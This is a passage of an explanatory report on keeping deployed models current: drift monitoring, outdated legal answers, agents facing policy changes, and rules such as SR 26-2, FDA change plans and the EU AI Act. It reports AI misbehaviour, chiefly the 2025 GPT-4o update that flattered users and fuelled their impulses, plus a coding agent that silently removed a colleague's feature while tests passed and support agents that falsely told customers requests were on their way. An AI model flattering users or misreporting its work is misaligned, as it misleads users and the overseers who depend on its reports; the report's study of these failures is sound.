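
ΔR = Σ r̄_c Δw_c + Σ w̄_c Δr_c

where a bar means the average of the two dates. The first sum is the effect of a changing mix of cohorts, and the second is the effect of changes within them. Suppose 20% of existing users' messages and 60% of new users' messages ask for personal advice. If new users grow from 10% to 40% of the traffic, the overall share rises from 24% to 36%, all of it from the first sum. The company should then test its rules on the kinds of request that new users make. It has no reason yet to change how the chatbot treats everyone else.

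Monitoring a new group of users separately can also reveal a problem sooner. Suppose reviewers find that 5% of answers to existing users are wrong, and that 20% of answers to a new group are. If the new group accounts for one conversation in 15, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 6%. With the same tolerance for false alarms as the bank in the earlier examples, the best-tuned CUSUM chart needs about 3,640 checked conversations to detect that rise. A chart for the new group alone needs about 59, which a random sample of about 885 conversations would contain.

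If each conversation counts towards only one chart, splitting the data by sign-up date doesn't increase the total number of false alarms. Adding sets of charts by region and by age would roughly triple that number. The company also has to guess in advance which groups will matter, and Chatterji's results suggest that splitting by sign-up date alone would miss some changes.

Public chat data are a poor substitute for a company's own data. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users, and that many of its prompts seem to come from automated programs, especially after August 2024. This is another reason not to apply the results of the prompt experiment to ordinary users. Usage also differs widely among the big chatbots. Anthropic put coding at 36% of its Claude sample in September 2025, while programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages.

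### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

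OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, combined to increase sycophancy. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The update generally did well on standard sets of questions. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users', and people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, mainly in its tone and style, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released the update. No release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

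A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because adding users would have made the score more precise but not a better measure of good advice. The test measured approval partly through the same thumbs-up ratings that the new training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, and by Sunday early use and feedback had shown that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By comparison, a new model takes 28 days to deploy at the Luxembourg bank. OpenAI could act so quickly because its own update had caused the problem and the old model was still available, but a rollback can't reverse a change in what users want.

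OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, called that explanation "paper thin". In a much more detailed second account, on 2 May, OpenAI admitted that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus of its safety work.

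This slower change would have been easy to miss in a chart of topics. Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, though some personal advice probably falls under other headings, such as health. That share was about 50 million messages a day at June 2025 volume, and would have been about 9 million a year earlier. The number of people at risk from a flattering answer can therefore grow several times while the topic's share stays flat.

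The rollback also did not solve the whole problem. The commentary cites accounts of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions before the April update, and suggests that the update made this existing pattern much worse. How often this happens is unknown.

### Rules for releases, reliance and teenagers

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release even if A/B test results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

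Under these rules, a tester's impression can now stop a release even when its metrics are good. That will sometimes delay a harmless update. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the rules work, because the public doesn't see releases that OpenAI blocks.

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It reported that mental-health experts found 42% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations involving emotional reliance. Across the topics they reviewed, the experts agreed only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined "undesirable", and the result doesn't cover how users fared afterwards.

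OpenAI introduced parental controls for teenagers' accounts in September 2025. Parents can link their account to their child's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, to apply stricter protections to accounts that probably belong to minors. The published usage studies can't show whether these measures have helped, because they exclude everyone who gives an age under 18.

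### The cost to privacy

Rules like these require software to examine very personal conversations. To find teenagers' accounts, OpenAI has to analyse adults' behaviour too. Research that distinguishes changes in people's habits from changes in who uses chatbots is also more intrusive than counting topics, because it has to link each person's conversations over several months. For its June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to up to 20 of each person's sessions.

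The companies limit what researchers can see. Chatterji's team never read the messages, and software removed identifying details from them before classification. To study occupations, the team used a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 people. Hicke and Tomlinson reported only averages over more than 200 users.

These safeguards make the measurements harder to check. The team could not read ChatGPT messages, so it compared the classifier with human judgement on WildChat, whose users are unusual. The classifier may be less accurate on ordinary people's messages. The study also left out deleted conversations and people who had opted out of having their messages used for training. If people are more likely to delete their most personal conversations, the 1.9% figure is too low.

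Privacy protection can also delay the detection of a change. OpenAI's (2026) report on the Signals data describes withholding figures for small groups and using *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to published statistics. In the textbook version for a count of people, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, and adding or removing one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy and more noise.

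With ε = 0.1, the noise in each published count has a standard deviation of about 14 people. That is negligible for a group of a million. But if a group grows from 100 to 120 people, the increase is no larger than the typical noise in the difference between the two published counts. New uses of a chatbot start in small groups, so outsiders who rely on such data will see them late. The company can spot them sooner in its own records, but only by examining those few people more closely.

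## Since 2023: laws and company policies that change after training

A chatbot company that monitors conversations can detect new kinds of questions, but not a change in the correct answer to an old one. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who wanted to object to a landlord's notice of termination had to do so in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, section 574b of the German Civil Code has allowed tenants to object in any legible text that names the sender, including an email. Tenants might have asked a chatbot in the same words in December 2024 and February 2025 whether an email was enough, but the correct answer had changed from no to yes.

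A language model's knowledge is in its parameters, which stop changing when training ends. If a model's knowledge cutoff is in autumn 2024, its training data includes years of textbooks and legal advice that give the old tenancy rule, and little or nothing about the new one. The parameters contain no sign that the old rule has expired, so the model states it as confidently as a rule that is still in force.

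Models also give outdated answers about changes that happened well before their training cutoff. In 2024 PBS reported a test in which four of five chatbots said that people in Nevada couldn't register to vote in the last weeks before an election. Nevada has allowed registration on election day since 2019. The models' training data probably included pages about the change, but also many older pages and pages about states with earlier deadlines.

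### Questions about amended German law

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) measured how often models make this mistake. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions from successive versions of six German statutes. A lawyer and two senior law students kept 312 of them, rejecting those with legal errors and those where the old and new versions led to the same result.

Of these questions, 115 concern amendments made after 1 November 2024, a date later than the knowledge cutoffs of the two models tested on them, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each model answered unaided, with its own web search, and with each of two systems that looked up statutes by date. The table shows how many answers reached the right outcome and how many also earned full marks for legal reasoning. Another model marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

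| Set-up | ChatGPT-5.1, right outcome | ChatGPT-5.1, fully correct reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7, right outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, fully correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 40% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Web search | 47% | 3% | 63% | 17% |
| Statutes filtered by date, closest passages | 83% | 50% | 87% | 51% |
| Statutes filtered by date, table of contents | 83% | 46% | 83% | 50% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. The unaided models did worse because they were applying the old law. The experts kept only questions on which the two versions of the law lead to different outcomes, so a model that applied the old law perfectly would have got every outcome wrong. When the unaided models did reach the right outcome, their reasoning was at least partly mistaken.

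The models were instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline with a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. In the unaided set-up they received no legal texts, yet ChatGPT answered all 115 questions, while Claude declined 22.

Web search helped Claude much more than ChatGPT. ChatGPT earned full marks for applying the right version of the law in 17% of answers with search, compared with 14% without it. Its gain may have been small partly because search was optional, and a model with high confidence in the old rule is unlikely to look it up. Old versions of statutes that remain online may also have contributed.

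### How date filtering works

For the tenancy question, the system first uses a text pattern to find the relevant date, d, in February 2025. The model names the statute that applies, here the Civil Code. The software then keeps only the version of each section that satisfies

start date ≤ d < start date of the next version

This removes the old section 574b before the model can read it. One system then finds the six remaining passages closest in meaning to the question and retrieves the sections that contain them. In the other, the model selects sections from the statute's table of contents. Both systems give the model the full text of the selected sections, and it writes its answer from them.

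The two systems performed about equally well. When the researchers removed the date filter for one set of questions, accuracy fell substantially, so retrieval by topic alone was not enough.

This test was easier for the filter than real clients' questions would be, because the researchers had put a date in every question. If a tenant leaves the date out, the system has to ask for it or assume the question is about today. A question can also contain several dates. If the landlord's notice arrived in December 2024 and the tenant objected in January 2025, the dates fall on either side of the amendment. The date of the objection decides which form is valid, but matching a text pattern can't identify which date matters.

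The system also needs every past version of every section, with dates. Germany has no official machine-readable database of this kind, so the researchers used buzer.de, a private website.

### Applying new law to old facts

A model that knows the latest law can make the opposite mistake and apply it to events that happened before it took effect. In one of the test questions, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge is available to authorise it. The order was unlawful at the time. Since 24 August 2017, the police have been able to order such samples themselves in certain traffic cases, so today's law gives the wrong answer.

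Prior and colleagues gave 113 questions of this kind to three newer models. The table shows the share of right outcomes.

| Set-up | ChatGPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 50% | 35% | 37% |
| Web search | 47% | 64% | 40% |
| Statutes filtered by date, closest passages | 73% | 79% | 50% |
| Statutes filtered by date, table of contents | 73% | 81% | 44% |

Another 84 questions each required several sections of law. In one, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The auditor's liability was then capped at €1 million, but the cap has since risen to €1.5 million, so applying the current cap would wrongly award the full loss. These questions were only modestly harder when the system had supplied the right versions of the sections.

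With web search, the models did 20 to 24 percentage points better on questions set after October 2014 than on older ones. In the other set-ups, the difference was about 5 points and could have been due to chance. Search engines tend to return the current version of a statute, which is the wrong one for an old case. Updating a model more often has a similar limitation, because each update adds another version that the model has to distinguish from the earlier ones.

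### Which version was in force?

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have all released newer models since that test. A newer model may well get the 2025 tenancy rule right, but it will miss amendments made after its own cutoff. It may also be unable to give the history of a law that it otherwise gets right. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Chinese statutes and court cases, without giving the models documents in which to look up the statutes. The table shows the accuracy of two of the eight models, first when answering directly and then when reasoning before answering.

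| Question | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, with reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, direct | Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did this version take effect? | 79% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| Was this version in force on this date? | 67% | 91% | 64% | 93% |
| Which version was in force on this date? | 60% | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| How many days lie between these two events? | 98% | 98% | 72% | 99% |

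With reasoning, both models did the date arithmetic almost perfectly and were good at checking a version that the question named. They had much more trouble naming the version themselves, and reasoning didn't help with that. In about 85% of the wrong answers across all models, the statute was right and only the version label was wrong.

Reasoning did change the kind of mistake GPT-5.4 made. The share of these cases in which it left out the label fell from 60% to 30%, while the share in which it invented one rose from 8% to 19%. Some of the omissions may have been shorthand, since the benchmark treats a title without a label as the original version of the law.

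The researchers took the correct answers to the first three questions from a table of versions and dates. An AI system could look them up the same way, so there is little reason to make a model recall them.

### When the record of amendments is incomplete

Somebody has to keep such a table up to date. Legislatures usually publish an amendment as an instruction, such as replacing two words in a section, and an editor then *consolidates* it, working the change into the full text. A 2025 experiment, cited in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), suggests that language models are not yet reliable enough to do this unchecked. Their text matched the official version exactly for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. An inexact match can be harmless, but a wrong word can reverse a statute's meaning, and date filtering would then give the model the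 wrong text, labelled as current law.

Some companies have a second model, called a judge, check each answer before users see it. Shah and colleagues tested whether judges notice when an answer cites a document that has since been replaced. They used 48 replacements from the official index of internet standards. For each replacement, the judge saw an answer citing the old standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new standards.

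In one version of the test, the judge also received a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the replacements, so the record wrongly listed 24 of the old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
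| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges had the evidence in both cases but mostly relied on the record instead. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced.

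When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every error, but a simple lookup would have done the same. A judge is therefore most useful where the record has a gap, but these judges stopped checking there. The experiment used short summaries of technical standards, so the size of the effect may differ for statutes.

### Voting rules in the 2026 midterms

American election rules pose the same problem on a large scale, because each state sets its own deadlines and can change them between elections. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study, conducted before the November 2026 midterms, in which nearly a third of the answers about voting from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) described a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which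 leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that chatbots got worse during the autumn. Neither measures how many errors came from changed rules. An incomplete answer may omit a rule that hasn't changed in decades, and a voter guide can contain mistakes unrelated to dates. The Nevada answers are clearer evidence of outdated information, because a specific older rule no longer applied.

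A chatbot can avoid much of the risk by sending voters to their state's election website, which officials update when the rules change. This fallback doesn't require the chatbot to know whether anything has changed. But the States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that, in a test, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to authoritative information less than half the time.

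### Support agents and changing company policy

Companies change their policies more often than legislatures change statutes, and they may record a change only in an edited page or a team chat. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated companies to test whether AI systems can keep up with such changes. An AI coding agent, the *builder*, reads a company's documents and chats and creates a customer-support agent. The documents then change five times, and the builder has to update the support agent each time without being given a list of changes.

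The larger company, an invented airline, starts with about 10,400 documents, only a few of which contain the 21 rules that decide customers' cases. After each update, the researchers worked out the correct result for every test case under the revised rules, which let them separate the cases into three groups. New-rule cases depend on a policy that didn't exist before, and changed-rule cases depend on a revised one. Unchanged-rule cases show whether an update has broken something that used to work.

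Six builders each made six kinds of support agent. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran all the finished agents, so differences between them came from how the builders had stored the rules. A case counted as solved only if the company's system ended up with every required change and no forbidden ones.

| How the support agent stores and finds rules | New rule | Unchanged rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
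| Network of linked rules | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Rewritten notes, file search | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Rules written into prompts | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Original documents, file search | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Rewritten notes, search index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Original documents, search index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

Devanathan and colleagues found that agents working from the original documents scored 11 to 13 points lower on changed rules than on new ones, while the others scored 3 to 7 points lower. But every kind of agent also did worse on unchanged rules than on new ones, so the new-rule cases may have been easier. Agents using the original documents scored 7 points lower on changed rules than on unchanged ones, while the other four kinds scored only about 1 point lower on average. Rewriting the notes therefore seems to help mainly because it removes the old rule. The researchers ran each combination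 only once, so small differences in the table may be chance.

A few outdated rules did little harm. In one hotel-refund case, agents that held three or four old versions of a rule passed all 14 attempts. With six or more old versions, the pass rate fell from about 70% to about a third, even though the agents had every current rule they needed.

The agents did worse when a rule was missing. In a separate test with an invented software company, the researchers deleted the sentence naming the team that handled requests to export audit logs. The support agent should have left the field blank or passed the request to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every such case. They sent customers to a team that appeared only in a retired note and told them the request was on its way.

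### Changes that nobody announces

The airline's agents could find each new policy in the documents, but the agent in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gets no such text and has to infer both the rule and the change from results. Each case is described by several numbers, and the agent chooses one of four actions for it, from the mildest to the strongest. A hidden rule determines which action is best. Before each batch of cases, the agent can test the rule on examples it makes up.

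The simplest kind of rule adds up weighted factors:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

A higher score calls for a stronger action. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. Another factor replaces one of the old ones, and the effect of a remaining factor reverses, so w₂ becomes −w₂. In a fraud system, for example, a long-standing account might go from lowering the risk to raising it.

The best of the eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67% on a scale where random choices earn 0% and perfect ones 100%. GPT-6 Sol scored 62%, and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna 35%. When the rule changed, the six models that had learned something useful lost an average of 27 points in the next batch. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

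The models were much better at detecting a replaced factor than a reversed one. In 17.7% of episodes, they identified both the factor that had left and the one that had taken its place but missed the reversal. In 4.1%, they caught the reversal but missed the replacement. An agent that misses a reversal and keeps using the old sign gets the score wrong by 2w₂x₂, twice the error from continuing to count a factor of the same size that no longer matters. The tenancy amendment was also a reversal, because an email used to make the objection invalid and now makes it valid.

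One reason for the misses is that agents often stopped questioning what they had learned. In 36% of the relevant episodes, they gave the same description of the rule before and after the change. When they had to run more tests, the average number rose from 34 to 54, but the average score fell by 2 points. Keeping earlier cases and results in view, which the standard version of the benchmark hides, raised the score by 9.4 points. So the models could often use good evidence but were poor at choosing tests that would produce it.

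### Changes in the middle of a programming task

Programming agents face both kinds of change, because other people may edit the code or alter a tool while an agent is working. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) paused 17 systems partway through a task and made two copies of each system's work. They introduced a relevant change into one copy, such as a colleague's edit, a new requirement or a different way of calling a tool, and left the other as it was.

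GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the unchanged tasks and 25% of the changed ones. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 62% and 18%. All 17 systems did worse after a change, although part of the drop may come from stricter marking, since a changed task can add requirements. In one case, while fixing something else, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a feature that a colleague had added to the code. All 39 original tests passed, so a company relying on them would have missed the loss.

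The systems did best when a user had changed the code directly. Kimi K3 succeeded in both copies in 64% of those cases. None of the 17 systems did so when a tool or login session had changed, or when the agent had to replace outdated evidence. These zeros might mean that the marking was too strict. Every scenario had to have at least one valid solution, but that doesn't establish whether the checks were reasonable.

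*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied slower changes, in which each new task uses a later version of the same software, workflow or user's preferences. Agents solved 39.6% of these tasks on average. One common problem was that an agent's memory kept only the newest rule. If a customer still uses an older version of the software, or the company rolls back to it, the agent no longer has the rule it needs.

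This finding is compatible with the airline experiment, where old rules did harm, if old versions stay on file but out of the agent's normal view. Xu and colleagues tried this by saving each change to memory along with the old entry, the reason and the evidence. The agent uses the latest memory by default and looks at the history only when a task requires it. The gains were small, at 1.5% on single tasks and 3.7% on complete sequences. Date filtering for statutes works the same way, except that software, not the agent, selects the version.

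### What agents can work out and what people must supply

An agent can detect a change by itself if its mistakes have quick, visible consequences. *PRECEPT* (Shahmansoori, 2026) proposes that an agent halve its confidence in a learned rule each time the rule fails and discard it after two failures. This method reacts quickly when a tool has stopped accepting a command, but it works less well if valid rules sometimes fail by chance. A good rule with a 5% failure rate would reach its second failure after 40 uses on average. If the two failures had to come in a row, the rule would last about 420 uses on average, and the agent would still need only two attempts to discard a rule that always fails.

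A wrong legal answer from a chatbot rarely produces any sign of the error. A tenant who posts a signed letter because a chatbot said email wasn't valid will probably never find out that the letter was unnecessary. A voter who stays at home because a chatbot said registration had closed has no reason to report an error. The model therefore has to get the new text of a law, the date it took effect and the versions it replaced from outside sources. The same is true of arbitrary company decisions, such as which team handles audit logs.

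Even when an agent could discover a new rule by experiment, telling it the rule is usually safer. An agent can run tests in AdaExploreBench without penalty, but a support agent that tests refund rules on real customers pays out real money.

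## Since 2011: official rules for changing a deployed model

A company that learns of a new law or a new kind of customer still has to change its model, and the new version may have its own faults. A bad update cost Knight Capital about $460 million in 2012, and another made ChatGPT flatter its users in 2025. Regulators therefore have to consider both outdated models and their replacements. American bank supervisors leave most decisions to the bank, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews important changes to medical software before they reach patients. The European Union's AI Act falls between the two.

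### Bank models in the United States

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published joint advice on *model risk*, the risk of losses and bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, applied to all the banks the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models. The agencies asked each bank to have people independent of a model's developers test it, to compare its predictions with real outcomes, and to review it at least once a year. They also asked banks to watch for changes in their products, clients or markets that might make a model unsuitable.

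SR 11-7 was formally only advice. But in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the advice counted as a rule under the law that lets Congress overturn regulations.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with what the law firm Davis Polk calls a more principles-based approach. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It no longer sets a yearly review; the timing now depends on the model. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

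Under SR 26-2, monitoring should check whether a model still works as expected when products, exposures (the amounts a bank could lose), activities, clients or market conditions change, or when its data become less relevant. Bank staff can often see such changes before any outcomes are known. For example, when a bank starts lending to restaurants, its staff know that its old data include few of them, long before the first restaurant fails to repay.

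If the model no longer works as expected, the guidance lists three possible responses: an overlay, an adjustment or redevelopment. An *overlay* is a correction that staff apply to the model's output. Suppose a model predicts that 4% of borrowers will default, and 6% do. The bank can multiply every prediction by 1.5 the same day, which makes the average right. But suppose the extra defaults all come from restaurants, which make up a fifth of borrowers. Restaurants then default at a rate of 14% and everyone else still at 4%, but the overlay predicts 6% for both groups. To tell the groups apart, the bank has to adjust the model or build a new one.

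SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, so it does not cover operating rules that take a simple if-then form. In the Worldline-style fraud system, the statistical score would count as a model, but the hand-written blocking rules would not. The bank has to catch any mistakes in those rules through its general risk controls.

### Using a new model before validation

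A bank normally validates a model before using it, which means having it tested for errors and limitations. Under SR 26-2, an urgent business need may justify using a model before it has been validated. The bank should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

Whether that is wise depends partly on how soon mistakes become visible. Suppose the fraud bank's error rate has risen from 5% to 8%. A retrained model should bring it back to 5%, but validation takes 28 days. The new model might also have a fault that raises the error rate to 20% and that validation would find. The bank checks 200 random decisions a day, or 5,600 in 28 days. The table shows how many of those decisions would be errors if the bank switches to the new model immediately, and how many if it keeps the old one until validation is complete.

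| | Outcomes arrive at once | Outcomes arrive after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Errors avoided if the new model is sound | 168 | 168 |
| Extra errors if it is faulty | 7 | 672 |
| Early use reduces expected errors if the chance of a fault is below | 96% | 20% |

If the bank learns outcomes immediately, a well-tuned CUSUM chart detects the fault after about 59 checks, and the bank returns to the old model. When outcomes arrive 60 days late, the faulty model runs for all 28 days without any sign of trouble. If the bank limits the new model to a tenth of payments, the model can cause only 67 extra errors in the second column, but it can also prevent only 17. The 20% limit stays the same, so restricting the model's use reduces the worst possible loss without making early use more worthwhile. "Monitoring more closely" also helps little with consumer loans, whose outcomes may take one to three years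 to arrive.

### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which acts on its own, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's fraud score but not a chatbot that answers customers. The OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still only planned when The Daily Record (2026) reported on it in June. It would not create new rules, but would help the agencies decide whether any are necessary. The OCC's (2026) list of bulletins issued by 2 December does not include the request, so it had apparently still not appeared more than seven months after it was announced.

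Supervisors have been asking questions in private instead. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three US regulators were questioning banks about AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its bank examiners that partly fills the gap. Following an executive order, it calls AI "Super Intelligence". Examiners can judge a system by the harm it could do and by how much it decides alone, however simple its technology is. A rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2, by contrast, does not cover simple rules.

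According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that a bank could reassess a system after any material change, set monitoring thresholds according to how fast the system changes, and test in advance how to suspend the system and what to use instead. The framework also covers models that an outside supplier continuously updates, which can change a bank's system without any action by the bank. It sets no requirements for banks.

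In April the agencies left generative AI out of their guidance, citing the speed of change. The OCC gave the same reason in November for revising the new framework regularly. Regular revisions help keep the framework current, but a bank that builds its controls around one version may have to rebuild them for the next.

### Medical devices: approving a change before making it

A company that significantly changes a medical device in the United States usually has to apply to the FDA again. The agency aims to decide on the most common type of application, the 510(k), within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. A company that retrained its software every three months could have an application pending almost all the time.

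In 2019 the FDA proposed reviewing some changes before the company makes them, and Congress wrote the idea into law at the end of 2022. The agency issued final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan have three parts:

- a description of the modifications the company intends to make
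- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their impact, including benefits and risks

The company submits this *change control plan* with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can later make any change in the plan without another application, as long as it follows the agreed methods. The FDA therefore judges the change and its tests without seeing the new version or its test results.

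The agency's 2019 discussion paper gives an example from intensive care. Software analyses a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer expects to retrain it on new data so that it gives fewer false alarms but still catches as many real emergencies. If the retrained version passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it.

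If the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot advertise this under the same plan, even if the prediction is accurate, and needs to submit a new application. The FDA reviewed an alarm about a patient's present condition, and the agreed tests measured how well the software recognised that condition. A prediction needs different tests, and doctors may respond to it differently, for instance by giving a drug to a patient who still looks well.

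### How long the agreed tests take

Under a plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to wait for the FDA to review a new version, but it still has to collect evidence. Suppose the current alarm catches 90% of emergencies, and the plan allows a new version only if a test shows with 95% confidence that it catches more than 85%. If the new version is exactly as good as the old one, the manufacturer needs about 380 emergencies to have a 90% chance of passing. At five usable cases a day, collecting them takes 11 weeks. If the plan allows a drop of only 2 percentage points instead of 5, the manufacturer needs about 2,100 emergencies, which takes 14 months. A strict plan can therefore be much slower than a 90-day review, though the review would also require test data.

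The version used for comparison also matters. If each version may be up to 5 percentage points worse than the one before, three successive updates can each meet the standard and still lower the share of emergencies caught from 90% to 75%. In 2021, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this gradual decline, which drug researchers call *bio-creep*. In their simulations, it occurred regularly under simple approval policies. Policies that limited the number of bad approvals prevented most of the harm without blocking many good updates.

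These guarantees depend on the patient population staying the same, and a regime change can alter it. Comparing every version with the original prevents bio-creep, but the original's 90% detection rate was measured on earlier patients. If patients are now sicker, a new version that catches 85% of cases may be better or worse than the original would be today. To find out, the manufacturer has to run both versions on current patients, so it must keep the original available and wait for those patients' outcomes.

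### The EU's AI Act

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its main duties apply to *high-risk* systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, screen job applicants or form part of many medical devices. The credit category excludes fraud detection, so these duties would probably not apply to the fraud model in the earlier examples, but they would apply to the same bank's model for personal loans.

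Before putting the system on the market, the *provider*, usually the company that developed it, must check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Afterwards the provider must carry out *post-market monitoring* by collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. IBM, in a comparison with SR 26-2, describes the purpose as detecting performance drift or unintended harm. The Act makes monitoring a legal duty, whereas SR 26-2 lets a bank choose how to monitor its loan model.

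A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects whether the system meets the requirements and the provider did not plan it in the first assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

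Suppose a lender's documentation says that its loan model will retrain every month on newly repaid and defaulted loans, within set limits on accuracy. Those updates need no new assessment. In a pandemic, when lenders let many borrowers pause their payments, the lender might add data about each borrower's industry. If the documentation does not mention this change and it affects the model's accuracy or its treatment of different groups, the lender has to assess the model again. Using the model to choose job applicants would also require a new assessment, even if its code stayed the same, because its purpose would be different.

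For loan models and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out the new assessment itself, so it doesn't have to wait for an official. Medical devices often need an outside body's approval. The exemption for planned changes therefore spares a lender paperwork and testing, while it can spare a device manufacturer the wait for outside approval.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An amendment postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Europe therefore has no experience yet of how often planned changes will qualify for the exemption.

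### Changes that nobody planned for

The three systems differ most when something happens that the company did not expect.

| | US banks under SR 26-2 | US medical devices | EU high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts a change | The bank | The FDA | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body |
| When a planned change can start | When the bank is satisfied | When it passes the agreed tests | When it meets the documented conditions |
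| What an unplanned change needs | The bank's own validation, possibly after use begins | A new application if the change is significant | A new assessment if the change is substantial |

A plan can list responses that work for several future events, even though it cannot list every event. Nobody writing a plan for sepsis alerts in 2018 would have included Covid, but they could have included a higher alert threshold for any period when more than 12% of patients had an alert, along with a test of how many sepsis cases the new threshold would miss. In 2020, the share of patients with an alert in the 24 hospitals reached 15% two weeks after the first Covid case. A hospital with such a plan could then have tried the tested threshold instead of choosing between too many alerts and none.

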